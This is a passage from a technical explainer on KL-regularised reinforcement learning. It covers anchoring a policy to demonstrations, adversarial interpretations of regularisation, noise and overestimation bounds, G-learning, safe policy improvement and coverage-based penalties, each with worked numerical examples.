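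As λ falls to 0.2, the agent departs from imitation by moving probability from B to A. Its estimates for those two actions are correct, so the true value rises from 0.747 under imitation to 0.926. Below λ = 0.2, B has almost no probability left, and the agent moves probability from A to C. The true value peaks at about 0.931 near λ = 0.165, then drops almost to 0.2 as λ falls further. At λ = 0.2, the policy's true value is 0.074 below that of the best action, and the error in C's estimated value accounts for about half of that gap.

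The agent can't find the best λ from its own estimates. The estimated value keeps rising as λ falls, reaching 1.2 for the greedy policy, which has the lowest true value in the table. Choosing λ from the bound gives 0.42, where the loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.59. The actual loss there is 0.13, compared with 0.07 at the best λ. The anchoring is stronger than this case needs because the bound allows for the same amount of error in any of the three values.

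The results depend heavily on how much probability the anchor gives the overestimated action. If the anchor took C 49% of the time and B 1%, the anchored policy at λ = 0.5 would earn 0.525, less than the 0.603 from pure imitation. Anchoring can still help below the 0.135 mark. With anchor probabilities of 0.10 for A, 0.89 for B and 0.01 for C, the anchored policy at λ = 0.1 earns 0.655, more than three times as much as the greedy policy.

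### Anchoring as a game against an adversary

A regularised policy can also be interpreted as solving a worst-case problem, and several papers use this to explain why regularisation makes policies robust. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a general version, in which a policy that maximises a regularised objective is also optimal, without regularisation, for a reward altered by an imaginary adversary. The adversary tries to make the agent's best achievable reward as low as possible but is penalised for its alterations. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) gives a related result for entropy regularisation.

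Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out what a KL penalty allows the adversary to do. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of action a, with negative values for increases. For any policy π, the regularised objective in one state equals the smallest value of

Σ π(a) · [Q(a) − Δ(a)]

that the adversary can reach while satisfying

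Σ π0(a) · exp(Δ(a)/λ) ≤ 1.

Leaving every reward unchanged already meets the constraint with equality, because the anchor's probabilities sum to 1. The adversary must therefore offset any cut in reward with an increase elsewhere in the same state. Its most damaging choice against π is Δ(a) = λ·ln(π(a)/π0(a)), which lowers the reward of every action that the agent takes more often than the anchor does and raises the reward of every action that it takes less often.

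In the three-action example at λ = 0.2, starting from the agent's estimates, the adversary lowers the value of A by 0.11 and C by 0.31 and raises B by 0.39, which makes all three worth 0.887. The agent then has no reason to prefer one action to another, as is the case at the equilibrium of such a game. The policy also scores 0.887 on the estimated regularised objective, and it earns at least that much under any alteration within the budget.

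A larger λ gives the adversary a larger budget and lowers the floor. As λ approaches zero, the adversary can make almost no cuts, so the floor holds for little beyond increases in reward. As λ becomes very large, the budget allows almost any change that does not lower the anchor's average reward. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the effect in a small grid world where the agent gains 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping into water. Next to the goal, the worst-case alteration lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the reward for moving towards the water. The most strongly regularised agent is robust to the largest such alterations but has the lowest regularised objective.

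The floor is the useful part of the result. Optimality for the altered reward is less informative than it appears, because every policy, even a careless one, earns the same total under a reward of this form and is therefore optimal for it. Husain and colleagues show that the totals are equal in a step of their proof.

### Why the floor may not cover the actual error

The budget depends on λ and the anchor's probabilities, not on how much data the agent has or which of its estimates are wrong. Husain and colleagues say that the choice of regularised objective determines the adversary's budget. The floor therefore applies to the actual error only if that error satisfies the constraint.

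In the three-action example, the error never satisfies the constraint. The estimates exceed the true rewards by Δ = (0, 0, 1), so the left side of the constraint is 0.99 + 0.01·exp(1/λ), which is above 1 for every λ. The constraint also fails whenever the agent overestimates an action that the anchor sometimes takes and underestimates none. Because the exponential function is convex, an error can satisfy the constraint only if the estimates are too low on average under the anchor, or exactly right for every action the anchor takes.

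The estimated regularised objective can be falsely reassuring when the error exceeds the budget. At λ = 0.05 the estimate is 1.002, which would be a floor on what the policy earns if the error were within the budget, but the policy earns only 0.582. Lowering all three estimates by 0.770 would bring the error within the budget without changing the policy, but the floor would then be only 0.23, and calculating the 0.770 requires knowing the error.

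The adversary's options also depend on how one writes the regulariser. Adding a constant to the objective leaves the optimal policy unchanged but changes which rewards the floor covers. Brekelmans and colleagues show this for entropy regularisation, whose usual form omits the anchor from the constraint. With Δ = 0, the sum is then the number of actions instead of 1, so the unaltered reward falls outside the budget and the adversary can only raise rewards. Writing the same regulariser as a divergence from a uniform anchor removes the anomaly. Brekelmans and colleagues also compare their result with earlier work by Derman, Geist and Mannor, who obtain the same regularised objective from a smaller set of altered rewards with a different shape.

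Other regularisers protect against other kinds of change. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that earn extra reward for visiting a wide range of states, and derives a constraint that combines changes across states. According to *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this type of regularisation improves robustness to spatially correlated changes. A KL penalty on the policy corresponds to a separate budget in each state. Errors with a common cause, such as a network that overestimates the value of every narrow street in town, are linked across states, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) states that the existing equivalence results do not cover such errors.

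Regularisation can still help against an error outside the budget, as the three-action table shows. Husain and colleagues ran a small test with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that uses entropy regularisation. In a pendulum swing-up task, they added about 5 to the reward wherever it was −5 or lower, so that bad positions looked better than they were. They trained agents on the altered reward and measured them on the true one. Some entropy regularisation gave better results than none, but a weight of 1 hurt performance. A similar test with a simulated running robot also showed a gain at moderate weights and a decline at a weight of 2.5. These tests cover only two tasks, with alterations chosen by hand, and the implicit anchor was uniform instead of learned from demonstrations. The results support the idea that an intermediate strength can help, but they don't test the worst-case floor.

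The adversary's budget has to reflect the agent's actual uncertainty to protect against the agent's likely errors. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes such an adversary for language models trained on human preferences. The adversary shifts a probability distribution over each answer's possible reward towards low rewards, subject to a KL penalty with weight β. For a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the worst-case reward is μ − σ²/(2β), so more uncertain estimates are lowered more. The paper distinguishes the role of β from that of the weight on the penalty for leaving the anchor, and notes that the two need not be equal.

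For the three actions with β = 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.5 for C would lower its estimate from 1.2 to 0.575, while a standard deviation of 0.1 for A would lower its estimate only from 1.0 to 0.975. Even a greedy policy would then choose A. But if the agent were overconfident about C and gave it a standard deviation of 0.1 as well, C's estimate would fall only to 1.175, and the greedy policy would still choose it.

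## Does anchoring protect against random noise in value estimates?

The limits ε²/(2λ) and 2ε hold even for the most harmful pattern of errors, which random noise rarely produces. Suppose the estimates for both roads at the depot gate contain zero-mean noise. The driver's clone takes the ring road 80% of the time whatever the estimates are, so the average error in the estimated value of its choices is zero over many sets of estimates. An agent's average error becomes positive only if it shifts probability towards actions whose values happen to be overestimated, so limiting how far it moves from the clone also limits this error.

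### The change-of-measure bound

The bound applies to noise without extreme outliers. A zero-mean error e is *sub-Gaussian* with scale σ if the average of exp(t·e) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every number t. The probability of a large error then falls off at least as fast as under a bell curve of width σ. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is sub-Gaussian with this scale, and so is any zero-mean error that stays between −σ and σ. By a lemma in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), averaging n independent outcomes that each lie between 0 and 1 reduces the error's scale to 1/(2√n), which is 0.1 for 25 outcomes. Heavy-tailed errors are not sub-Gaussian, because the probability of a huge error falls off more slowly than under any bell curve.

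The main tool is an inequality that holds for any function f of the actions:

Σ π(a) · f(a) ≤ KL(π‖π0) + ln Σ π0(a) · exp(f(a)).

The inequality is called a *change of measure* because it bounds an average under the agent's policy using an average under the anchor and the divergence between the two. It follows from the solution of the regularised objective. With λ = 1 and f in place of Q, log Σ π0(a)·exp(f(a)) is the highest value that Σ π(a)·f(a) − KL(π‖π0) can reach under any policy π. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) credits the result to Donsker and Varadhan (1975).

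The bound on noise takes three more steps.

1. Put f(a) = t·e(a), where t is any positive number, and divide by t. The policy's average error, Σ π(a)·e(a), is then at most KL/t + (1/t)·ln Σ π0(a)·exp(t·e(a)).
2. Average over the noise. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, and each exp(t·e(a)) averages at most exp(t²σ²/2). The last term is therefore at most tσ²/2, whatever probabilities the anchor assigns.
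3. The sum KL/t + tσ²/2 is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals

σ√(2·KL).

The policy usually varies with the noise, and KL here is the policy's average divergence. *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning* (2017) uses the same scaling by t, but to limit the gap between a model's training loss and its loss on new data.

At a divergence of 0.5 nats, the limit on the average error is exactly σ. Any fixed policy can serve as the reference, so the limit also applies to a greedy policy measured against the uniform policy. With n actions, the two are always ln n nats apart, which gives a limit of σ√(2 ln n), or 3.03σ for 100 actions. If the errors are independent and Gaussian and the actions are equally good, the actual average error for 100 actions is 2.51σ, which makes 10 units look like 12.5 when σ is 1 unit. For the same 100 actions, an agent with a uniform anchor and λ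 = σ moves about 0.48 nats from the anchor and picks up an average error of about 0.97σ, just under the limit of 0.98σ at that divergence.

An agent can calculate its own divergence from the anchor, so with a reasonable estimate of σ it can check how much of an apparent improvement might be noise. At λ = 1, the van's policy looks 0.20 parcels better than pure imitation and lies 0.109 nats from the anchor. If that is its average divergence and the route estimates have noise of σ = 0.5 parcels, the error from noise can average as much as 0.23 parcels, which could account for the whole improvement.

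### Conditions on the bound, and where it is loose

The errors of different actions can depend on each other, but the anchor must not depend on them. Suppose the driver came to prefer the town centre after three lucky mornings, and the firm estimates the centre's value from those same mornings. The same luck then makes her clone favour the centre and makes the centre's estimate too high, so imitation itself has a positive average error. The proof fails at step 2, which requires the anchor's probabilities to be fixed before the noise enters.

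Measuring the agent's dependence on the noise directly gives a sharper bound. *Mutual information* measures, in nats, how much one random quantity reveals about another. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) combines it with the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to bound errors in average rewards when an agent's earlier results influence which action it samples next. The same approach gives a bound of σ√(2I) here, where I is the mutual information between the noise and the chosen action. The golden formula, as *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* calls it, implies that I never exceeds the average divergence from a fixed anchor.

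The KL divergence and the mutual information can differ widely. If the town centre were truly better by ten times the noise, the greedy policy would choose it almost regardless of the errors. The mutual information and the actual error would then both be close to zero, but the policy's divergence from the driver's clone would still be 1.609 nats, and the first bound would allow an error of 1.8σ. The KL bound is loose here because it counts every departure from the clone, including those justified by true differences in value.

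### Replacing the maximum inside learning

The noise also enters the learning rule, through the maximum that Q-learning takes over the estimates at the next state. An anchored agent can use the best value of the regularised objective instead:

Q̂(s,a) ← r + γ · λ · ln Σ π0(a′|s′) · exp(Q̂(s′,a′)/λ).

This is a *soft backup*. It approaches the ordinary maximum over the actions the anchor ever takes as λ approaches zero, and the anchor's average as λ grows.

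Suppose each estimate at the next state is its true value plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The average of exp(e/λ) is then exp(σ²/(2λ²)). Moving the average inside the logarithm, as in step 2, shows that the noise raises the soft value by at most

λ · σ²/(2λ²) = σ²/(2λ)

on average. The same limit holds for sub-Gaussian noise. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) has the same term, with 1/λ written as β, in a bound on a learner's average loss. The number of actions does not appear in it. The noise cannot lower the soft value on average either, because the soft value is a convex function of the estimates.

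For the 100 actions worth 10 units each, with σ = 1, the ordinary maximum averages 12.5. A soft backup with a uniform anchor and λ = 1 averages 10.49, just under the limit of 10.5. Over the long chain of such states with γ = 0.9, the excess approaches 22.6 units under the ordinary maximum but stays below 4.5 under the soft backup. The formula is uninformative below about λ = 0.2σ, because it then gives a limit above the ordinary maximum's bias of 2.51σ, which the soft bias never exceeds.

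However, anchoring can put the soft value as much as λ·ln(1/π0(a*)) below the value of the best action, a*, even when the estimates are exact. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) gives a corresponding bound for tasks that go on indefinitely and count the average reward per step. The optimum of the regularised problem is at most λ·ln(1/p) below the true optimum, where p is the smallest probability that the anchor gives any action. With p = 0.01 and λ = 1, this bound is 4.6 units per step.

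Maximising over noisy estimates biases the value upward and averaging under the anchor biases it downward, so an intermediate λ can make the two biases cancel. In an example with two actions worth 1 and 0, estimates with independent Gaussian noise of σ = 1, and a uniform anchor, the maximum is on average 0.20 too high and the anchor's average is 0.50 too low. The soft value is on average 0.20 too low at λ = 1 and about right at λ = 0.35. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* proves that such a λ always exists if the estimates are unbiased, because the soft value changes continuously between the two extremes. However, an agent would need to know the true values to find it.

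### G-learning

In the same paper, Fox, Pakman and Tishby turned the soft backup into an algorithm called G-learning. After each experience, it moves one entry in a table of estimates a fraction of the way towards the soft target. The anchor is a fixed "prior policy", which can express rough knowledge, for instance that walking into a wall is usually a bad idea. With a fixed λ, the estimates converge with probability 1 to the regularised optimum. They converge to the true optimum only if λ shrinks as they improve, so the algorithm sets λ = 1/(kt) after t updates. The constant k came from five preliminary runs on each task.

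The main test was an 8 × 8 grid with walls, in which the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. The agent can step in any of eight directions or stay put, and in open space a random slide follows 80% of its moves. A fourth task used a grid with a cliff along one edge, no slides, and a cost of 5 for walking off the cliff. The constants imply the following anchoring strengths.

| Task | Cost of each step | λ after 1,000 updates | λ after 250,000 updates |
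|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed cost | 1 | 1 | 0.004 |
| Grid, noisy cost | Gaussian, mean 1, standard deviation 2 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Grid, random costs | Gaussian, mean between 1 and 3, standard deviation 4 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Cliff | 1, or 5 for a fall | 1,000 | 4 |

In the grid tasks, the best schedule kept the anchor strong for longer when the costs were noisier. If the noise σ falls like 1/√t, the sum of the two biases, λ·ln(1/π0(a*)) + σ²/(2λ), is smallest when λ also falls like 1/√t. G-learning's schedule weakens the penalty faster than this, and the paper leaves finding the best schedule to future work. Tying λ to a running average of the size of the updates gave similar results.

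Fox and colleagues compared the methods over 100 runs by the average bias of the estimates, their average absolute error, and the extra cost of the greedy policy they imply. On both grids with noisy costs, G-learning did better on all three measures than every other method, including ordinary Q-learning, Double Q-learning (which uses two sets of estimates to reduce overestimation) and a rule that widens action gaps. Its advantage was smaller when costs were fixed. Pure averaging under the prior, with no maximising, also did better than Q-learning early in every grid task, because Q-learning first had to undo decisions based on very few samples, but it later fell behind.

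In the cliff task, the agent chose its own moves but took a random one 10% of the time. The Q-learning agent walked along the edge and sometimes fell. The G-learning agent took a path further away, because a safe policy near the edge has to rule out downward moves, which is a large departure from a uniform prior, while random moves further inland do little harm. G-learning also reached the correct values faster than Q-learning or Expected SARSA, which learns the value of the policy it follows.

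These experiments support using soft backups against noise, but they provide little evidence about demonstrations because they all used a uniform prior. The paper warns that an incorrect prior can hinder learning. The grids were also small enough to store the values in a table, and G-learning had the benefit of the tuning runs.

### A moving anchor averages past errors

A penalty for departing from the agent's own previous policy reduces noise in a different way. Start from a uniform policy, let q_j be the estimates at update j, and apply the exponential formula with each new policy as the next anchor. After k updates, the policy is proportional to

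exp((q_0 + q_1 + … + q_(k−1))/λ).

It depends on the sum of all the estimates so far, so errors of opposite sign cancel. Vieillard, Scherrer and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, turned this observation into a bound. Let ε_j be the error in update j, meaning the difference between the update the agent makes and the exact one. The policy after k updates then falls short of the optimal action values by at most

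(2/(1−γ)) · ‖(ε_1 + … + ε_k)/k‖ + (4/(1−γ)) · v/k,

where ‖·‖ is the largest absolute value over all states and actions, and v = (r_max + λ·ln A)/(1−γ) for rewards of size at most r_max and A actions. The proof assumes that the agent includes the penalty in its value updates, keeps its estimates within the possible range and computes each new policy exactly.

Without the penalty, the standard bound has two corresponding terms:

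(2γ/(1−γ)²) · [(1−γ) · Σ γ^(k−j) · ‖ε_j‖] + (2/(1−γ)) · γ^k · r_max/(1−γ).

The square brackets contain a weighted average of the sizes of the errors, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. The factor in front grows with the square of 1/(1−γ).

For example, let γ = 0.9 and r_max = 1, and suppose the largest error in every update is 0.01. The standard bound settles at 1.8 whether or not the errors are random. With the moving anchor, the first term of its bound is 0.2 if the same error recurs in the same place at every update. If each error has zero mean given everything that came before, the average error shrinks towards zero and the policy converges to the optimal one. In a simple experiment with random errors, Vieillard and colleagues found that the method with the moving anchor converged and the unregularised method did not.

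The averaging takes time. With four actions and λ = 1, the second term takes about 9,500 updates to fall below 0.1, whereas the corresponding term in the standard bound takes 73. A larger λ slows the agent further, though it also made learning somewhat steadier in the experiment.

The averaging removes only the part of the error that changes from update to update. A systematic error, such as the overestimate of the blocked alley, recurs and so stays in the average. The errors of neural networks in deep reinforcement learning fall between these two cases. The agent often trains one network repeatedly on overlapping data, so successive errors tend to be similar, and averaging them removes less noise than averaging the same number of independent errors would.

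### Why a fixed anchor does not inherit the result

With a fixed demonstration anchor π0, the policy after k updates is π0·exp(q_k/λ), rescaled to sum to 1. It uses only the latest value estimates, q_k. Earlier errors affect q_k through bootstrapping, but they do not offset the latest error when the policy chooses an action.

Vieillard and colleagues cover the special case of an agent with a fixed uniform anchor (entropy regularisation) and no penalty for leaving its previous policy. Their error bound then reduces to the standard one, with no averaging of errors across updates. A cloned anchor only adds an adjustment to each action's value that is the same at every update, so the result carries over as long as the clone gives every action some probability. A fixed anchor protects the agent by limiting the effect of noise in the current estimates to σ√(2·KL), and more updates alone do not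 shrink that limit.

An agent with a fixed anchor must therefore average out noise when it estimates values. G-learning does this by moving each estimate only part of the way to its new target, in steps that shrink as visits accumulate. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) bounds the squared error of such an estimate by two terms, provided the agent has seen the state and action at least once. The first term falls in inverse proportion to the number of visits, and the second carries over errors from later steps.

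The two kinds of anchor can also work together. Let the agent pay λ per nat for leaving the clone and κ per nat for leaving its own previous policy. Starting from the clone, the same algebra gives

π(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s) · exp(h(s,a)/λ),

where h is a moving average of the estimates that keeps a fraction β = κ/(κ+λ) of its old value at each update. This is the ordinary anchored policy with smoothed estimates. With κ = 9λ, β is 0.9, and independent noise in h has 23% of the standard deviation that it has in a single estimate. The clone's influence does not fade, as it would with the moving penalty alone.

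Vieillard and colleagues analyse this combination with a uniform policy in place of the clone. The moving average never removes the noise completely, and the bound again grows with the square of 1/(1−γ). A larger β leaves less noise in the end but slows progress at the start.

They also added the penalties to DQN, a deep Q-learning algorithm, and tested it on balancing a pole (ten runs per setting) and on the Atari game Asterix (three runs per setting). Most variants beat plain DQN over a wide range of settings. For a given amount of entropy regularisation, medium to strong penalties for leaving the previous policy usually did better, and such a penalty alone nearly matched the best results from combining the two. One variant did worse on Asterix when the penalty was very strong. These results do not test the theorem directly, because a neural network cannot compute the new policy exactly,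 and the Asterix sample is small.

### Later refinements

*Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) lets the strength of the moving penalty vary between updates. The error at update j is weighted by 1/λ_j, where λ_j is the penalty strength at that update. Raising the penalty when value estimates are poor therefore reduces their influence on the final policy.

Other papers analyse how much data the averaging saves. Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, assume a simulator that can supply a sample for any state and action. When the target accuracy is high enough, their version needs close to the fewest samples that any method could achieve in the worst case. They describe this as the first such result for a simple algorithm that neither builds a model of the environment nor adds a separate step to reduce variance. *Value Mirror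 Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a recursion for the variance of the total discounted cost, which is used in analyses of this kind, and extends it to regularised costs and randomised policies.

*StaQ* (Davey, Shilova et al., 2025) relaxes two of the original conditions in the version that combines a moving penalty with entropy regularisation. It shows that errors still average out when the moving penalty affects only the choice of policy and not the value updates, and that they also do so in policy iteration, which evaluates each policy fully before changing it. Two earlier analyses of a similar scheme had instead suggested that errors do least harm with no moving penalty.

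The exact policy depends on every past estimate, which in deep reinforcement learning means storing every past network. StaQ keeps only the last M networks and rescales the weight given to each. For a large enough M, it still converges to the optimum of the entropy-regularised problem when the estimates are exact, and the extra error from dropping older networks falls exponentially as M grows. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, increasing M improved performance up to a threshold, beyond which the results were close to those of the exact method.

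## What can be proved when values are learned from limited data?

The limit ε²/(2λ) depends on the largest error in any estimate, and with limited data that error is usually in the estimate for the action that appears least often. In the earlier three-action state, the anchor chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, so 100 recordings of its choices would include about 50 of A, 49 of B and one of C. If single outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.07 for the estimates of A and B and 0.5 for the estimate of C. One lucky recording could raise C's estimate to 1.2 when its true value is 0.2. Making C's estimate as accurate as A's is with 100 recordings would take about 5,000 recordings in all.

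A bound on the error of every action must allow for the error on action C, even when applied to a policy that never takes C. Most proofs about limited data instead start from the average error on the recorded actions and establish how far that accuracy carries over to other policies.

### Coverage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well recordings made by the anchor represent a policy π with the coverage coefficient

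C(π) = Σ π(a) · π(a)/π0(a),

averaged over states if there are several. The anchor's own coefficient is 1. In the three-action state, a policy that always takes A has a coefficient of 2, and one that always takes C has a coefficient of 100. If the anchor never takes an action that π uses, the coefficient is infinite.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error under π is at most

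√(C(π) · Σ π0(a) · e(a)²).

With errors of 0, 0 and 1, the mean squared error under the anchor is 0.01. The inequality bounds the average error at 0.14 for the policy that always takes A, whose actual error is zero. For the policy that always takes C, the bound is 1, which equals its actual error.

Under a *single-policy concentrability* guarantee, the amount of data required depends only on how well the data cover the policy the agent is trying to match. Under an *all-policy concentrability* guarantee, it depends on the worst-covered policy the agent could choose. If the requirement is C(π)/τ² recordings for a tolerated loss of τ, ignoring constants, matching A to within 0.1 takes 200 recordings under a single-policy guarantee and 10,000 under an all-policy one. Huang and colleagues note that even a greedy algorithm achieves an all-policy guarantee. An imitation penalty therefore counts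 as protection against poor coverage only if it provides a single-policy guarantee.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, achieve safety by counting. Their method, SPIBB, learns from a fixed set of recordings made by a known baseline policy, which has the role of the anchor. ("Bootstrapping" in the title means falling back on the baseline, not estimating values from other estimates.) In each state the agent does the following:

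1. It counts how often each action appears in the recordings.
2. If the count is below a threshold N, it gives the action exactly the baseline's probability.
3. It gives all the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value.

With a threshold of 10, C keeps its probability of 0.01 and A gets the other 0.99. This policy earns 0.992, compared with 0.931 for the KL-anchored policy at its best λ. Raising C's estimate from 1.2 to 1,200 would not change the policy in this state.

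The agent follows the same rule when it estimates values from later states. It takes the maximum only over well-recorded actions and weights the others by their baseline probabilities. The driver never took the blocked alley behind the station, so the alley's inflated estimate gets zero weight, and the van correctly takes the ring road.

Let G be the improvement over the baseline that the agent estimates from the recordings. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true improvement is at least

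G − (4V/(1−γ)) · √((2/N) · ln(2SA·2^S/δ)),

where V is the largest possible size of the total discounted reward, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The theoretical threshold can be enormous. In a grid with 25 states and four actions, with γ = 0.95, V = 1 and δ = 0.05, reducing the deduction to 0.1 takes about 33 million recordings of every action whose probability the agent may change. Laroche and colleagues treat N as a setting to tune, large enough for safety and small enough to allow some improvement.

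The guarantee compares the agent with the baseline, not with the best policy. If C really were the best action, the agent would still take it only 1% of the time. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and a known baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) removes the need for a known baseline by estimating it from the same recordings, and still proves safety relative to the true baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a gradual limit, so that the policy can change more where the estimates are more certain. A KL penalty, by contrast, uses the same λ for well-recorded and barely recorded actions.

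### Demonstrations followed by practice

An agent that can practise has another way to deal with missing data. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* studies an agent that clones a demonstrator from N recorded runs of a task and then practises the task, paying λ for each nat of departure from the clone. Let g be the demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible reward, K the divergence KL(demonstrator‖clone) added up over the task, and u the agent's shortfall on the regularised objective. The agent's reward is then at most

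g + u + λK

below the best possible. The proof follows the same steps as the earlier derivation of the price of anchoring, with the demonstrator in place of the best action.

More demonstrations reduce K. If a driver always takes the ring road, the smoothed clone gives that choice probability (N+1)/(N+2) after N recordings, so K in that state is 0.105 nats after 8 recordings and 0.012 after 80. For a task with H steps, the paper proves that K falls like SAH/N, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method can do much better in the worst case.

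A smaller K allows a larger λ at the same cost in reward, and a larger λ reduces the amount of practice. The paper's algorithm comes within τ of the regularised optimum after about H⁵S²A/(λτ) practice runs. With λ set to about Nτ/(SAH), the total becomes

H⁶S³A²/(Nτ²).

Ten times as many demonstrations therefore cut the required practice to a tenth. Without demonstrations, the requirement also grows like 1/τ², but it does not shrink with N. These formulas show how the requirement scales, but they don't predict how many runs a real task needs. For 100 states, four actions and 20 steps, H⁶S³A² is about 10¹⁵.

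The theorem guarantees a loss of at most τ only if the demonstrator's own loss is at most τ/2. If the van driver delivers three fewer parcels than the best possible policy, the bound can't guarantee that the agent will fall short by fewer than three, no matter how many of her mornings the firm records, though the agent may still do better than she does.

The agent also uses practice to gather data missing from the recordings. In some runs, it picks a random step and takes the action whose value is most uncertain at that step. The result therefore doesn't apply to an agent that must learn from recordings alone.

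### Faster learning of a regularised target

The practice requirement above scales as 1/(λτ), while analyses of unregularised learning usually give 1/τ². Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove the 1/(λτ) rate for contextual bandits, in which the agent makes a single decision in each state. Averaging n outcomes reduces the squared error of an estimate roughly in proportion to 1/n. The loss on the regularised objective is quadratic in the error, so it falls as 1/(λn), whereas the standard analysis gives 1/√n. With λ = 0.25 and a tolerated loss of τ = 0.001, the two rates require 4,000 and 1,000,000 samples, ignoring constants and the size of the class of reward models. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm needs at least the smaller of 1/(λτ) and 1/τ² samples, up to the same factors. The fast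 rate is therefore an advantage only when τ is below λ.

Their algorithm first samples from the anchor until every reward estimate is within λ of the truth, which takes about D²/λ² samples. D² is another measure of coverage, the largest ratio between two reward models' squared disagreement on one action and their average squared disagreement under the anchor. In the second stage, the algorithm computes an anchored policy from these estimates, draws about 1/(λτ) more samples from it and fits the rewards again. Because the initial estimates are within λ, this policy's probabilities differ from the final policy's by at most a constant factor, so its data cover the final policy well. Coverage therefore adds to the number of samples needed instead of multiplying it. With D² = 100 and the numbers above, the stages take 1,600 and 4,000 samples. An agent with only a fixed set of recordings can't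 carry out the second stage.

Some later results concern agents that keep learning while they act. Hong and colleagues report that, by the main theorem of *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, the total loss over T rounds grows only logarithmically with T if the model class contains the truth. For fixed recordings, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that a data requirement of 1/(λτ) times a single-policy coverage coefficient suffices, and that the coverage factor is unavoidable under a KL penalty.

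All these results measure loss against the regularised optimum, which itself gives up reward to stay near the anchor. If the designers want reward within τ of the best action, the price of anchoring, λL, has to shrink as well. (L is ln(1/π0(a*)), as before.) Allowing half of τ for each part gives λ = τ/(2L), and the requirement becomes

1/(λ · τ/2) = 4L/τ².

The requirement returns to the slow rate, at about 2.8/τ² for an anchor that gives the best action a probability of 0.5. The penalty has therefore made a different policy easier to find, but it makes the policy with the highest reward easier to find only if the anchor is already close to a good policy. With demonstrations, K replaces L and shrinks like 1/N, which is why the practice requirement in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* falls as N grows.

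### Value models that cannot represent the truth

The fast rates assume that the class of models contains the true rewards or values. If a linear model has to describe traffic that isn't linear, some error remains however much data the agent collects. Hong and colleagues extend the analysis to this case. Let m be the largest error, over all states and actions, of the best model in the class. For contextual bandits, the total regularised loss over T rounds is at most of order

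(1/λ) · [d · ln(MT/δ) + T·m²],

where M is the number of models and d measures how many different observations it takes to pin down a model. Learning affects the first term, which grows slowly with T, so its share of each round's loss fades. The second term adds about m²/λ in every round for as long as the agent runs. With m = 0.05 and λ = 0.25, that is 0.01 per decision, leaving out constants.

The term scales with m², as does the loss from any bounded error, but it becomes much larger in long tasks. For H steps, it is H³m²/λ per run. With ten steps and the same m and λ, it equals 10, the maximum possible reward over ten steps in this setting, so the bound is useless. Getting the term below 1 would require m below about 0.016.

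Hong and colleagues define m by the worst error at any single state and action, which is a uniform bound in another form. If a model is wrong in one rare state, its accuracy everywhere else does not lower m. In sequential tasks the condition applies only to the value targets that the algorithm uses. The algorithm adds m to its uncertainty bonuses, so m must be known in advance. When it is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with several candidate values and selecting among them, which adds some overhead. The theorem assumes sub-Gaussian noise and an agent that keeps collecting data.

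### Why KL charges too little for rare actions

Huang and colleagues show that a KL penalty fails to give a single-policy guarantee for fixed recordings. They study *overoptimisation*, in which true reward falls while the estimated reward keeps rising, as in the three-action state when λ becomes too small. Their remedy adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which in one state is

χ²(π‖π0) = ½ · (Σ π(a)²/π0(a) − 1) = (C(π) − 1)/2.

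Consider a policy that raises a rare action to a probability of 0.5 and scales down the other actions in proportion.

| Anchor's probability of the rare action | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 12.1 |
| 0.001 | 2.76 | 125 |
| 0.0001 | 3.91 | 1,250 |

Each time the action becomes ten times rarer, KL rises by 1.15 and chi-squared becomes ten times as large. The variance of the action's estimated value also becomes about ten times as large, because the recordings contain a tenth as many examples of it. Chi-squared therefore grows roughly in proportion to this variance, while KL grows much more slowly. This problem did not arise with the earlier bound on noise, σ√(2·KL), because it used the same σ for every action.

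The chi-squared penalty also changes the form of the best policy, to

π(a) = π0(a) · max(0, (Q̂(a) − c)/λ),

where c makes the probabilities sum to 1. The estimated value now raises an action's probability linearly instead of exponentially. The next table compares the two penalties in the three-action state, with C's estimate still 1.0 too high.

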